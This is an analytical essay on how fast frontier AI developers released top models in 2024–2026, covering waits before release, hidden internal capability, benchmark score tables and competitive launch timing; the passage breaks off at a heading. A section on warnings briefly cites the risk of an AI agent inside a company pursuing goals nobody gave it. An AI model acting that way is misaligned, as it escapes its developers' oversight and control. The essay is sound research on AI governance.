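# Shorter release cycles for frontier AI models in 2024–2025 and what they show about hidden capability

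## Release intervals, waits and hidden capability

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models whose performance is at or near the best of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. In 2024 and 2025 their developers released new top models every few months, often within days of a rival. The faster pace has started an argument about how long companies have a new model before releasing it, which they always do for some time, and how much better their newest model is than anything the public can use.

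Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it held the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The longest lead since then was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. OpenAI had trained o1, an early reasoning model, by reinforcement learning to work through long chains of thought before answering. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 followed in March, April and August 2025, and GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days. Between GPT-4 and June 2026, seventeen models held the top score, for a median of about seven weeks each. Some led by less than the index's margin of error, and Epoch AI says that counting only clear differences would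 moderately lengthen several leads, which would reduce the contrast with GPT-4 but not remove it.

People draw opposite conclusions from shorter release cycles. Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, argues that competition now makes companies release models fairly soon after training and evaluating them, so staff learn about new capabilities not much earlier than outsiders do. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, argue that companies first use their most powerful systems internally for months. If so, each release would show what a company's best internal systems could do some time ago, and those systems would have improved since.

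### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a frontier model. They first collect and filter an enormous body of data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from that data over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Developers then refine it in post-training, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, they can often check whether an answer is correct and reward the model accordingly. They alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification, then add an interface, content filters and tools to make a product.

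No single day marks the completion of a model, and staff use unfinished versions, so the starting point for measuring the wait before release is somewhat uncertain. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, collects examples from system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model and its tests. Anthropic put several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 into provisional internal use during the late stages of training, and a growing number of staff used them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 mentions internal use of a "pre-final" version. Both models are from 2026, but they show how early internal use can begin. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes a similar legal point, that development, testing and deployment are hard to separate when one system serves several purposes at once. Even for GPT-4, Pistillo cites six months of internal availability before release,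 while Shlegeris counts about seven months from the end of pretraining.

Before release, the company also tests for dangerous abilities, sometimes with help from outside evaluators, but the tests can miss some. An *undiscovered* capability is one that nobody has yet found by testing, and even a model that millions of people use can have one. A *hidden* capability is one that a company's unreleased models have and publicly available models lack, whether or not the company has noticed it.

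Making a model public can take several steps. OpenAI published results for o3 on 20 December 2024, but Epoch AI dates the version people could use to 16 April 2025, 117 days later. A company may also begin with a restricted release, open only to selected organisations or vetted users. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that partners in a programme called Project Glasswing used the model to find and fix software bugs before its public release.

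"Release" here means the first day the general public could use the model, free or for a fee, in an app or through an API. Announcements and restricted releases do not count. A preview that anyone can use counts as the release of that preview version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines release more loosely, as making a model "accessible to others", which arguably includes restricted releases to partners. The stricter date makes the time before release look longer (by almost four months for o3, compared with the announcement date), but it is when anyone can check the company's claims.

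### Interval, wait and gap

Suppose a company called Larkfield releases a new top model on the first day of every quarter. Its *release interval*, the time between one release and the next, is three months. The interval for the whole industry is the time from any company's release to the next release by any company, and is much shorter.

The *wait* is the time between the day a model first becomes usable inside the company and the day of its release. Larkfield's release dates are compatible with very different waits:

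| Model | Release | First usable by staff, if the wait is seven months | First usable by staff, if the wait is three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 January | 1 June of the previous year | 11 December of the previous year |
| Model 2 | 1 April | 1 September of the previous year | 11 March |
| Model 3 | 1 July | 1 December of the previous year | 10 June |
| Model 4 | 1 October | 1 March | 10 September |

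Customers see four releases a year in either case. But if the wait is seven months, then when the public gets Model 1 on 1 January, Larkfield's staff have already worked with Model 2 for four months and Model 3 for one. A wait can be longer than the interval because the company has several models in progress at once, just as a car maker can launch a new model every year although each takes several years to design.

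If no rival sells anything better, Model 1 is the *public frontier* on 1 January, the most capable model that the general public can use. Model 3 is Larkfield's *internal frontier*, the most capable model it has. The *time gap* is the number of months by which the public frontier is behind the internal one. Model 1 first ran inside Larkfield on 1 June and Model 3 on 1 December, so the gap is six months. By the end of March it has grown to nine, because staff now have Model 4 and the public still has Model 1. With a wait of three weeks, staff and the public would have the same best model for about ten weeks of the quarter, and staff would be one model ahead for the last three.

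The *capability gap* is how far the public frontier is behind the internal one on a stated measure. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If Larkfield's models improve at that rate, each is 3.5 points better than the one before, and on 1 January the public frontier is 7 points behind the internal one, roughly the difference between o1 and GPT-5. The rate is based on released models, though, so outsiders can only assume that the internal frontier rises equally fast.

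A single score can also miss a lead in one subject. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model with gold-medal-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did not plan to release for months. GPT-5's own wait, however short, doesn't measure that model's lead in mathematics. A wait can instead overstate hidden capability when a rival catches up. If another company releases something as good as Model 3 on 2 January, Larkfield no longer has any hidden capability, although it has released nothing and Model 3 will still have waited seven months by July.

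"Companies release more often" and "companies hold less back" are therefore separate claims. Inferring a shorter wait before release from a shorter interval between releases requires a further premise, for instance that the same pressure shortens both. Shlegeris relies on something like this premise. It is reasonable to believe about firms in a race, but it is a claim about how companies behave, and testing it requires dates from inside them.

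### Unreleased models and models in internal use

Writers on this subject often use the term "internal deployment", but not always in the same sense. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, deliberately drop "exclusively". Their definition covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model.

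The broader definition makes sense for their purpose, since a model with access to a company's training systems could do damage there whether or not it is on sale. But it would be misleading when the question is hidden capability, so it is better to keep two terms. An *unreleased model* is one that the general public cannot use. A *model in internal use* is one that staff use for the company's own work, whether or not it has been released. The snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 were both unreleased and in internal use during late-stage training. A model that has only run in tests is unreleased but not in internal use, and anyone can buy many of the models in internal use.

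Much of the evidence that people cite for unreleased, more capable models shows only that companies use AI internally. Stix and colleagues mention that Google used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. That is heavy internal use, but Google could have done it without a model better than its public ones. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its programming agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex releases. The researchers may have used a version that customers already had.

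Pistillo notes that a company may keep a model for its exclusive use temporarily or for the model's whole lifetime. Models that are never released do not appear in any list of releases, so an average of known waits before release covers only models that eventually came out. If companies keep some of their best models permanently, such an average will understate hidden capability.

### Why the wait matters for warnings

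Outsiders mostly learn of a dangerous ability when a company announces or releases the model that has it. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, criticises this practice in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It argues that some risks begin well before release, because thieves can steal the model, employees can misuse it, and an AI agent working inside the company can pursue goals that nobody gave it. Tests run only to prepare for a public launch come too late for these risks, so METR asks for tests before widespread internal use instead.

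People outside the developer also need time to prepare. METR gives the example of an image generator without its usual safeguards, which can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene. People who know that such a model exists can be more sceptical of pictures, which makes it harder for whoever has the model to deceive them.

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before the public announcement. Shlegeris puts the time between internal deployment and the published evaluation results at one month. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model could discover software vulnerabilities autonomously. In June, according to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, more than three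 and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing alone does not prove that AI found them. But if it did, a few weeks' notice of such an ability is valuable to anyone defending a computer system, and the Glasswing partners were able to start before everyone else.

In that case, as with o3, the company told the public about the model before releasing it. So the wait is better understood as an upper limit on how late a warning arrives, at least for models whose dangerous abilities the company has found and is willing to describe at release. A company can shorten the delay by publishing its test results early. California's SB 53 also forces some disclosure by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit summaries every quarter. These summaries go to a state office, however, and Charnock and colleagues observe that the law does not specify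 what information about internal deployments a developer must disclose or make public. A quarterly summary can also come too late, because a model with a six-week wait may enter internal use and reach the public between one summary and the next.

Even with an early warning, outside researchers still have to collect evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which risk ineffective or harmful measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Collecting that evidence takes time, and most researchers cannot start until they have access to the model. In the version of the Larkfield example with the seven-month wait, a team that gets Model 1 on 1 January and studies it for three months will publish on 1 April, a month after the company's staff began to use Model 4.

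## Release dates in 2024 and 2025

Most arguments about faster release cycles concern six companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI (Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok), Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The table lists their main models from early 2024 to December 2025. Release dates are from Epoch AI unless noted below, and scores are ECI values as of 1 September 2026.

| Company | Model | Release | Earlier announcement, if Epoch AI lists one | ECI |
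|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | – | 128.8 |
| | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | – | 135.8 |
| | o1 | 17 December 2024 (API) | 5 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| | o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | – | 141.5 |
| | GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | – | 137.6 |
| | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 20 December 2024 | 147.1 |
| | o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | – | 147.5 |
| | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | 150.0 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | – | 149.6 |
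| | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | – | 153.3 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 May 2024 | – | 127.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro, new version | 24 September 2024 | – | 132.7 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | – | 135.2 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 5 February 2025 | – | 135.6 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | – | 144.6 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | – | 153.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | – | 126.5 |
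| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | – | 130.0 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | 22 October 2024 | – | 134.3 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | – | 141.8 |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – | 143.0 |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | – | 144.4 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | – | 146.9 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | – | 150.0 |
| xAI | Grok-2, December version | 12 December 2024 | – | 130.8 |
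| | Grok 3 | 9 April 2025 (API) | 19 February 2025 (Grok-3 mini) | 139.1 |
| | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | – | 146.9 |
| Meta | Llama 3 70B | 18 April 2024 | – | 122.6 |
| | Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | – | 129.0 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 5 April 2025 | – | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | – | 124.6 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | – | 133.1 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | – | 139.7 |
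| | DeepSeek-R1, new version | 28 May 2025 | – | 142.0 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | – | 145.0 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | – | 146.5 |

Some of the dates in the table differ from the models' launch dates. The dates for o1 and Grok 3 are for the API versions. The Claude 3 Opus date matches the one in the model's version name, but Anthropic launched the model a few days later, on 4 March. The table dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 25 March 2025, as implied by Epoch AI's figure of 98 days for o1's lead, although Epoch AI's latest dataset gives 31 March and its earlier one gives 9 April. Most of these discrepancies are a matter of days, but Grok 3's is seven weeks, as long as some of the intervals below.

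### OpenAI's intervals

OpenAI has the longest series of top models, and its pace is simplest to measure along the main line starting with GPT-4, which it released on 14 March 2023.

| Step | Days | ECI points gained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 426 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | 122 | 7.0 |
| o1-preview to o1 | 96 | 6.9 |
| o1 to o3 | 120 | 4.4 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 126 | 3.3 |

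The interval between releases fell from fourteen months to four during 2024 and then stopped falling, so the 2025 dates alone show no acceleration. The five intervals after GPT-4o average 115 days, and the most recent is the longest.

The first figure makes the early period look a little slower than it was, because it leaves out a version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released on 9 April 2024, which scored 1.4 points above GPT-4. Counting it splits the 426 days into gaps of 392 and 34 days, so OpenAI still went more than a year without releasing a model that beat GPT-4 on the index.

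It is also debatable whether o1-preview and o1 are two models. OpenAI (2024) called o1-preview a preview and published evaluations of the next update alongside it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), from the same day, describes o1-preview as an early version of o1 and reports o1's results. If the two are one release dated from the preview, the intervals after GPT-4o are 122, 216, 113 and 126 days, which show no trend. If that release is dated from the API version, the intervals are 218, 120, 113 and 126 days, and the shortening continues until April 2025. Dating o1 from its announcement on 5 December matters less, since it changes 96 and 120 days to 84 and 132. In every version, the last two intervals of 2025 are close to four months.

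OpenAI's pace looks much faster if o3-mini, GPT-4.5, o3-pro and GPT-5.1 are also counted. The 120 days between o1 and o3 then split into intervals of 45, 27 and 48 days, the 113 days between o3 and GPT-5 into 55 and 58, and the 126 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 into 98 and 28. The average interval for 2025 becomes 51 days instead of 120, and by this count OpenAI seems to have doubled its pace since 2024.

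I don't think

 that comparison is fair, because it adds minor models to 2025 and not to 2024. OpenAI also released GPT-4o mini in July 2024 and further versions of GPT-4o in August and November. Epoch AI's scored list contains eight OpenAI launch dates in 2024 and ten in 2025, which is an increase of a quarter. Three of the four added models also failed to beat what OpenAI already sold. GPT-4.5 scored five points below o1, o3-mini about one point below it, and GPT-5.1 slightly below GPT-5. Only o3-pro set a new high for the company, by less than half a point.

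A stricter rule is to count only company records, meaning releases that scored higher than anything the same company had released before. By this rule, OpenAI had five record dates in 2024 (9 April, 13 May, 6 August, 12 September and 17 December) and five in 2025 (16 April, 10 June, 7 August, 7 October and 11 December). The average interval between records was 63 days from April to December 2024 and 72 days in the following year. Two of these releases, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, improved on the previous best by only 0.3 points or less. Since there is one in each year, leaving them out does not show an acceleration either.

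### Google, Anthropic and the rest

Google numbers its models by generation. Gemini 2.0 Flash came 211 days after Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro came 104 days after that, and Gemini 3 Pro came another 238 days later. The middle interval is short partly because the first 2.0 model was a Flash model, from Google's lighter line. The intervals between Pro models alone are even less regular, at 267, 48 and 238 days. The first interval starts from the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the earliest that Epoch AI scores, and any earlier public preview would lengthen it. The last interval, about eight months from 2.5 to 3, is the same in each case.

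Google released new versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro between generations, in May and June 2025. The May version scored below the March one. Including the June version splits the 238 days between the March version and Gemini 3 into periods of 72 and 166 days, so the longest period without a new Google record was the one just before Gemini 3.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company that sped up in 2025. Each of its eight models in the table set a company record, and the intervals between them were 112, 124, 125, 87, 75, 55 and 56 days. The pattern is partly due to Anthropic alternating between two lines, Sonnet and the larger Opus. The intervals between Opus models alone were 448 days from Claude 3 to Claude 4, then 75 and 111 days. But for a customer who wants the best Claude model, the interval halved from about four months to about two.

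Meta slowed down. Llama 3.1 405B came 96 days after Llama 3, Llama 4 came 256 days after that, and the company's next record, Muse Spark, came 368 days later, in April 2026. DeepSeek's intervals are irregular: 233 days from V2 to V3, 25 to R1, 128 to the new version of R1, 124 to V3.2-Exp and 63 to V3.2. xAI has too few scored models to show a trend. Its two intervals are 118 and 91 days if Grok 3 is counted from its API date, or 69 and 140 days if it is counted from February.

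### Why industry-wide counts exaggerate

Suppose five companies each release a model every 122 days. If their launches are spread evenly, the industry has one about every 24 days. A sixth company on the same schedule shortens this interval to about 20 days, even though no company has sped up. In general, release rates add, so the industry's average interval is 1 / (1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + …), where T₁, T₂ and so on are the companies' own intervals. The average therefore gets shorter whenever a new competitor arrives, and it depends as much on which companies are counted as on what those companies do.

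Company records show how much of this happened in practice. The last column will be useful for 2026.

| Company | Records in 2024 | Records in 2025 | Records in 2026, to 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Google | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| xAI | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Meta | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| All six | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Average interval | 23 days | 17 days | 12.5 days |

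The industry's average interval between releases fell by about a quarter from 2024 to 2025. Anthropic and DeepSeek each had two more records in 2025 than in 2024, Google and xAI each had one more, and Meta had one fewer, while OpenAI did not contribute to the decline. Part of xAI's increase may come from missing data, since only the December version of Grok-2 has a score. Launches also came in clusters, possibly because of rivals' plans, so the average of 17 days includes both several releases in one week and gaps of more than a month.

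The industry-wide interval helps someone choosing a model estimate how soon a better one might appear, but it is a poor guide to how quickly any one company releases its work. The four-month interval is a better starting point than the 17-day one for inferring what OpenAI holds back.

### The size of each step

A company can also release more often by dividing the same progress into smaller pieces. Checking for this requires a measure of how much better each model is. The ECI is convenient because its scale is linear, meaning that Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on it. Epoch AI sets the arbitrary zero point and unit by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch AI introduced the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time.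 By that conversion, a three-point gain means tasks about 50% longer.

OpenAI's largest steps were its first two reasoning models. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* and *o1*, its pages on the two models, give a sense of what a seven-point step meant at the time. On a set of mock problems for an American mathematics competition, GPT-4o got 6%, o1-preview 31% and o1 73%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o got 49%, o1-preview 50% and o1 77%. The time horizon rose from 9 minutes for GPT-4o to 20 for o1-preview and 39 for o1.

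OpenAI's gains were smaller after o1, though the period was no shorter. Its scores rose 13.9 points in the 218 days from GPT-4o to o1, and 7.3 points in the 233 days from o1 to GPT-5. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's 90% intervals that bring the two gains closest together, the second is smaller, at 9.1 points compared with 10.3.

It is much harder to say whether the steps kept shrinking within 2025. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 is 3.3 points in the September 2026 scores, but 2.0 in the edition that ended in December 2025 and 3.8 in the summer 2026 edition. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a more recent page, gives the model a score of 155, which makes the step five points. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so they shift when it adds models and benchmarks, and this step has varied by more than its original 2.0 points. The steps of 4.4, 2.9 and 3.3 points differ too little to support a trend.

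Google's gains from one generation to the next showed no downward trend. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 8.0 points above the first scored version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.5 points above Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Gemini 3 Pro added another 8.4. Google's steps were two or three times as large as OpenAI's in 2025, and the last one took about twice as long.

At Anthropic, steps and intervals did shrink together. Its first three steps, up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 5.1 points and 120 days. The next four averaged 2.0 points and 68 days. Anthropic therefore released models nearly twice as often, but improvement per month was somewhat lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model on Epoch AI's list, accounts for 7.5 of the earlier points, so the comparison depends on where one divides the series. Still, the extra releases in 2025 seem to reflect smaller steps more than faster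 progress.

### Changes of lead

Epoch AI's count of seventeen leading models since GPT-4 is probably the most widely repeated figure about release speed. Epoch AI counts models, so a company that replaces its own leading model also adds to the total. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead has "changed hands 17 times" since February 2024, which suggests that companies keep overtaking one another.

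The scores of September 2026 likewise give seventeen new leaders, from Claude 3 Opus to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In eight cases OpenAI overtook itself, for example when o1 replaced o1-mini and when GPT-5 replaced o3-pro. The lead passed from one company to another nine times:

| Company in the lead | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
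| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | still leading on 13 August |

The median company lead lasted 78 days, or eleven weeks, so the lead was more stable than a new leader every seven weeks would suggest. OpenAI was ahead for about 80% of the time between the end of February 2024 and June 2026, and three of its leads lasted around six or seven months. Google led twice, for about three weeks each time.

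The Decoder adds that the jumps between leaders now come faster but are smaller. Since o1, new leaders have typically beaten the previous one by about two points. That is smaller than the jumps for o1-mini and o1, which were each more than six points, but larger than those in early 2024, when Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each took the lead by 1.2 points or less.

The margins are so small that re-estimating the scores can change which model leads. In the data behind Epoch AI's seven-week figure, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. By September, Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead, although neither company had changed its model in the index.

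### The pace in 2026

OpenAI's release intervals shortened again in 2026. After GPT-5.2 in December, it released GPT-5.4 on 5 March (84 days later), GPT-5.5 on 23 April (49 days) and GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July (77 days). These intervals average 70 days, compared with 120 for the three steps of 2025. The gains also shrank, to 3.2, 2.2 and 2.4 points, but by less than the intervals. Counting GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, would split the first interval into 56 and 28 days, and that model already scored almost as high as GPT-5.4.

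Counting company records gives a different result for OpenAI because they include the Pro versions. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not beat it. OpenAI therefore set three records in the first seven and a half months of 2026, or about five a year. For the main line, comparing standard versions is better because it measures each model against its direct predecessor.

Anthropic's releases continued to get closer together. It set records with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Fable 5 on 9 June, at intervals of 73, 70, 42 and 12 days. The last interval is so short because Fable is a separate model line. Fable 5 made the second-largest gain of the four, 4.8 points compared with 5.0 for Opus 4.6.

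Across all six companies, the average interval between records fell to 12.5 days in 2026. But half of the eighteen records came from xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, whose models were several points behind the leaders. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together set a record every 25 days, compared with every 26 days in 2025 and every 33 in 2024. Most of the industry's apparent acceleration therefore came from companies that were catching up.

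Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, lists the releases of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 under September, Gemini 4 Carbon under October and Claude Fable 5.2 under November. If Gemini 4 Carbon was the first Gemini 4 model that anyone could use, Google took about eleven months to get from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4, its longest gap between successive generations since 1.5.

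## How rivals affected the timing of launches

A rival can make a company launch a finished model days or weeks sooner than planned, or build and release models faster all year round. Most of the evidence concerns the first effect.

The table lists five cases from 2024 and 2025. "Confirmed" means the company itself linked its release plans to a rival, "reported" means insiders told journalists about the link, and "inferred" means the dates are the only evidence.

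| Launch | Rival event | Status of the link |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Google I/O, 14 May 2024 | Reported; OpenAI denies it |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11 December 2024 | OpenAI's daily announcements, 5–20 December 2024 | Inferred |
| "Some releases" by OpenAI, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | Confirmed, but only as an intention |
| o3 ahead of GPT-5, 16 April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Inferred; OpenAI gave other reasons |
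| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Reported; OpenAI denies it |

### From GPT-4o to o3

OpenAI scheduled its GPT-4o event for exactly 24 hours before the keynote of Google I/O, Google's annual developer conference (9to5Google, 2024). Insiders said OpenAI chose the date to draw attention away from Google (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*). Safety teams had nine days for their tests and asked for more time, but Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told them the date could not change. OpenAI replied that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

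Relatives of two users who died by suicide have since made similar claims in court. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports one family's allegation that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved up the deadline to compete with Google. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that he overruled his safety team because he feared falling behind. These allegations add little about timing to what insiders had told reporters in 2024.

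Google tried something similar, showing a video of its own camera assistant about 45 minutes before OpenAI's event, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tried To Steal OpenAI's Thunder*. A company can post a video at an hour's notice, so announcements are much easier to time than releases.

The December 2024 case is weaker. OpenAI presented something new on twelve consecutive working days, from o1 on the 5th to o3 on the 20th, and Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on the 11th. Kowatek's *The AI war between Google and OpenAI has never been more heated* suggests that Google "jumped into gear" to outdo its rival. But every day in that period was within a day of an OpenAI announcement, so any Google release would have looked like a reply. Ma's (2024) *Google CEO urges employees to move faster and 'stay scrappy'* reports that Sundar Pichai told staff that month that they needed to "move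 faster as a company", which is evidence of general urgency but not of a decision about a particular date. Google could equally have prompted OpenAI, which showed o3 nine days after Gemini 2.0 Flash but did not release it until April.

A week after DeepSeek released R1, Altman made the clearest admission that a rival had affected launch timing. He called R1 an impressive model and added "we will pull up some releases", as The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'* reports, but he did not name the releases. OpenAI launched o3-mini four days later, but it had said in December that it planned to launch the model around the end of January, so R1 may not have changed that date.

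In April 2025 Altman changed OpenAI's release plans again. OpenAI had intended to build o3 into GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans GPT-5 release in "a few months"*, but now it would release o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, within weeks and GPT-5 some months later. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'* gives his reasons: OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had expected, combining everything in one system was harder than it had thought, and it needed enough computing capacity to meet demand. He did not mention rivals, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had just passed OpenAI's best model on the ECI.

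His reasons explain why GPT-5 was late but not why OpenAI released o3 in the meantime. Concern about losing the lead is one plausible motive. Another is that OpenAI had shown o3 in December and customers were expecting it in some form. If OpenAI had skipped o3 and still released GPT-5 when it did, its main line would have gone 233 days without a new model, about twice the usual interval.

### The "code red" and GPT-5.2

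On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, relays a report by the technology news site The Information that OpenAI would concentrate on improving ChatGPT, delay other projects such as advertising, and release a new reasoning model the following week. Four days later, iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red'* (2025) summarised a report by The Verge that OpenAI had moved the launch of GPT-5.2 forward from later in December to the 9th. OpenAI released the model on the 11th.

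OpenAI's executives rejected the idea that the model was a response to Gemini 3. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red "helps with the release" but was not why the model came out that week (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025). Kahn infers that OpenAI had finished the model before the code red memo, because selected customers had tested it for several weeks. Simo also told reporters that OpenAI works on several versions at a time (Axios, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025).

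These accounts are largely compatible. OpenAI could have worked on GPT-5.2 for many months, finished it in November, and still launched it a little early because of Google. If the original date was no later than 31 December, Google moved the launch forward by at most 20 days, and the interval since GPT-5 fell from at most 146 days to 126. So even in one of the best-documented cases, the rival affected only the last part of the interval.

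The change of date is also not strong evidence by itself. OpenAI often shifts its launch dates because of development problems, server capacity or rivals' announcements, according to the version of The Verge's report on techyes. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, says in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared code reds before to focus staff on one goal.

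### How often launches coincide by chance

Launches close together attract attention, but a crowded calendar produces many of them without any planning. Suppose that a company's rivals launch 24 models a year, which is about the rate at which OpenAI's five main rivals set company records in the first seven and a half months of 2026. A window of one day either side of a launch covers three days, so it contains 24 × 3/365, or about 0.2, rival launches on average. If the rivals choose their days independently and at random, the probability of at least one is

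1 − exp(−24 × 3/365) ≈ 18%.

A company with ten launches a year would then have an 86% chance of at least one such coincidence. At the 2025 rate of 16 rival records, a single launch has a 12% chance.

The release table shows at most a slight tendency for rival companies to launch models close together. Its 36 main models, released over 652 days, form 521 pairs of models from different companies. By chance, about 2.4 of these pairs would fall within a day of each other, or nearly three if companies launch only on weekdays. Three pairs did: GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the December version of Grok-2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Sixteen pairs fell within a week of each other, compared with about twelve expected by chance, but part of this excess comes from launches being more frequent in 2025 than in 2024.

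Companies may still time some launches around their rivals, since a few such launches would hardly change the totals. A better test is whether launches fall just before events that rivals have announced in advance. A launch on a random working day has roughly a 1 in 250 chance of falling the day before a particular conference. Even if OpenAI's rivals hold ten prominent events a year, the chance of falling the day before one of them is only about 4%. The timing of GPT-4o's launch is therefore suspicious even without the insiders' account, but the same-day launches of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp are not.

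OpenAI lost the top ECI score four times in 2024 and 2025 and regained it after 40, 84, 22 and 23 days, or 42 on average. If rivals had overtaken it at random points in a 120-day release cycle, the average would be 60, so the faster recovery could be another sign that OpenAI reacted to rivals' launches. But a rival is more likely to take the lead late in the cycle, when OpenAI's current model is old and the next one is nearly ready, so some of the difference would appear without any reaction. The next case also did not fit the pattern of quick recovery. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 and still had it 65 days later, although OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in the meantime.

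### Releasing early or waiting

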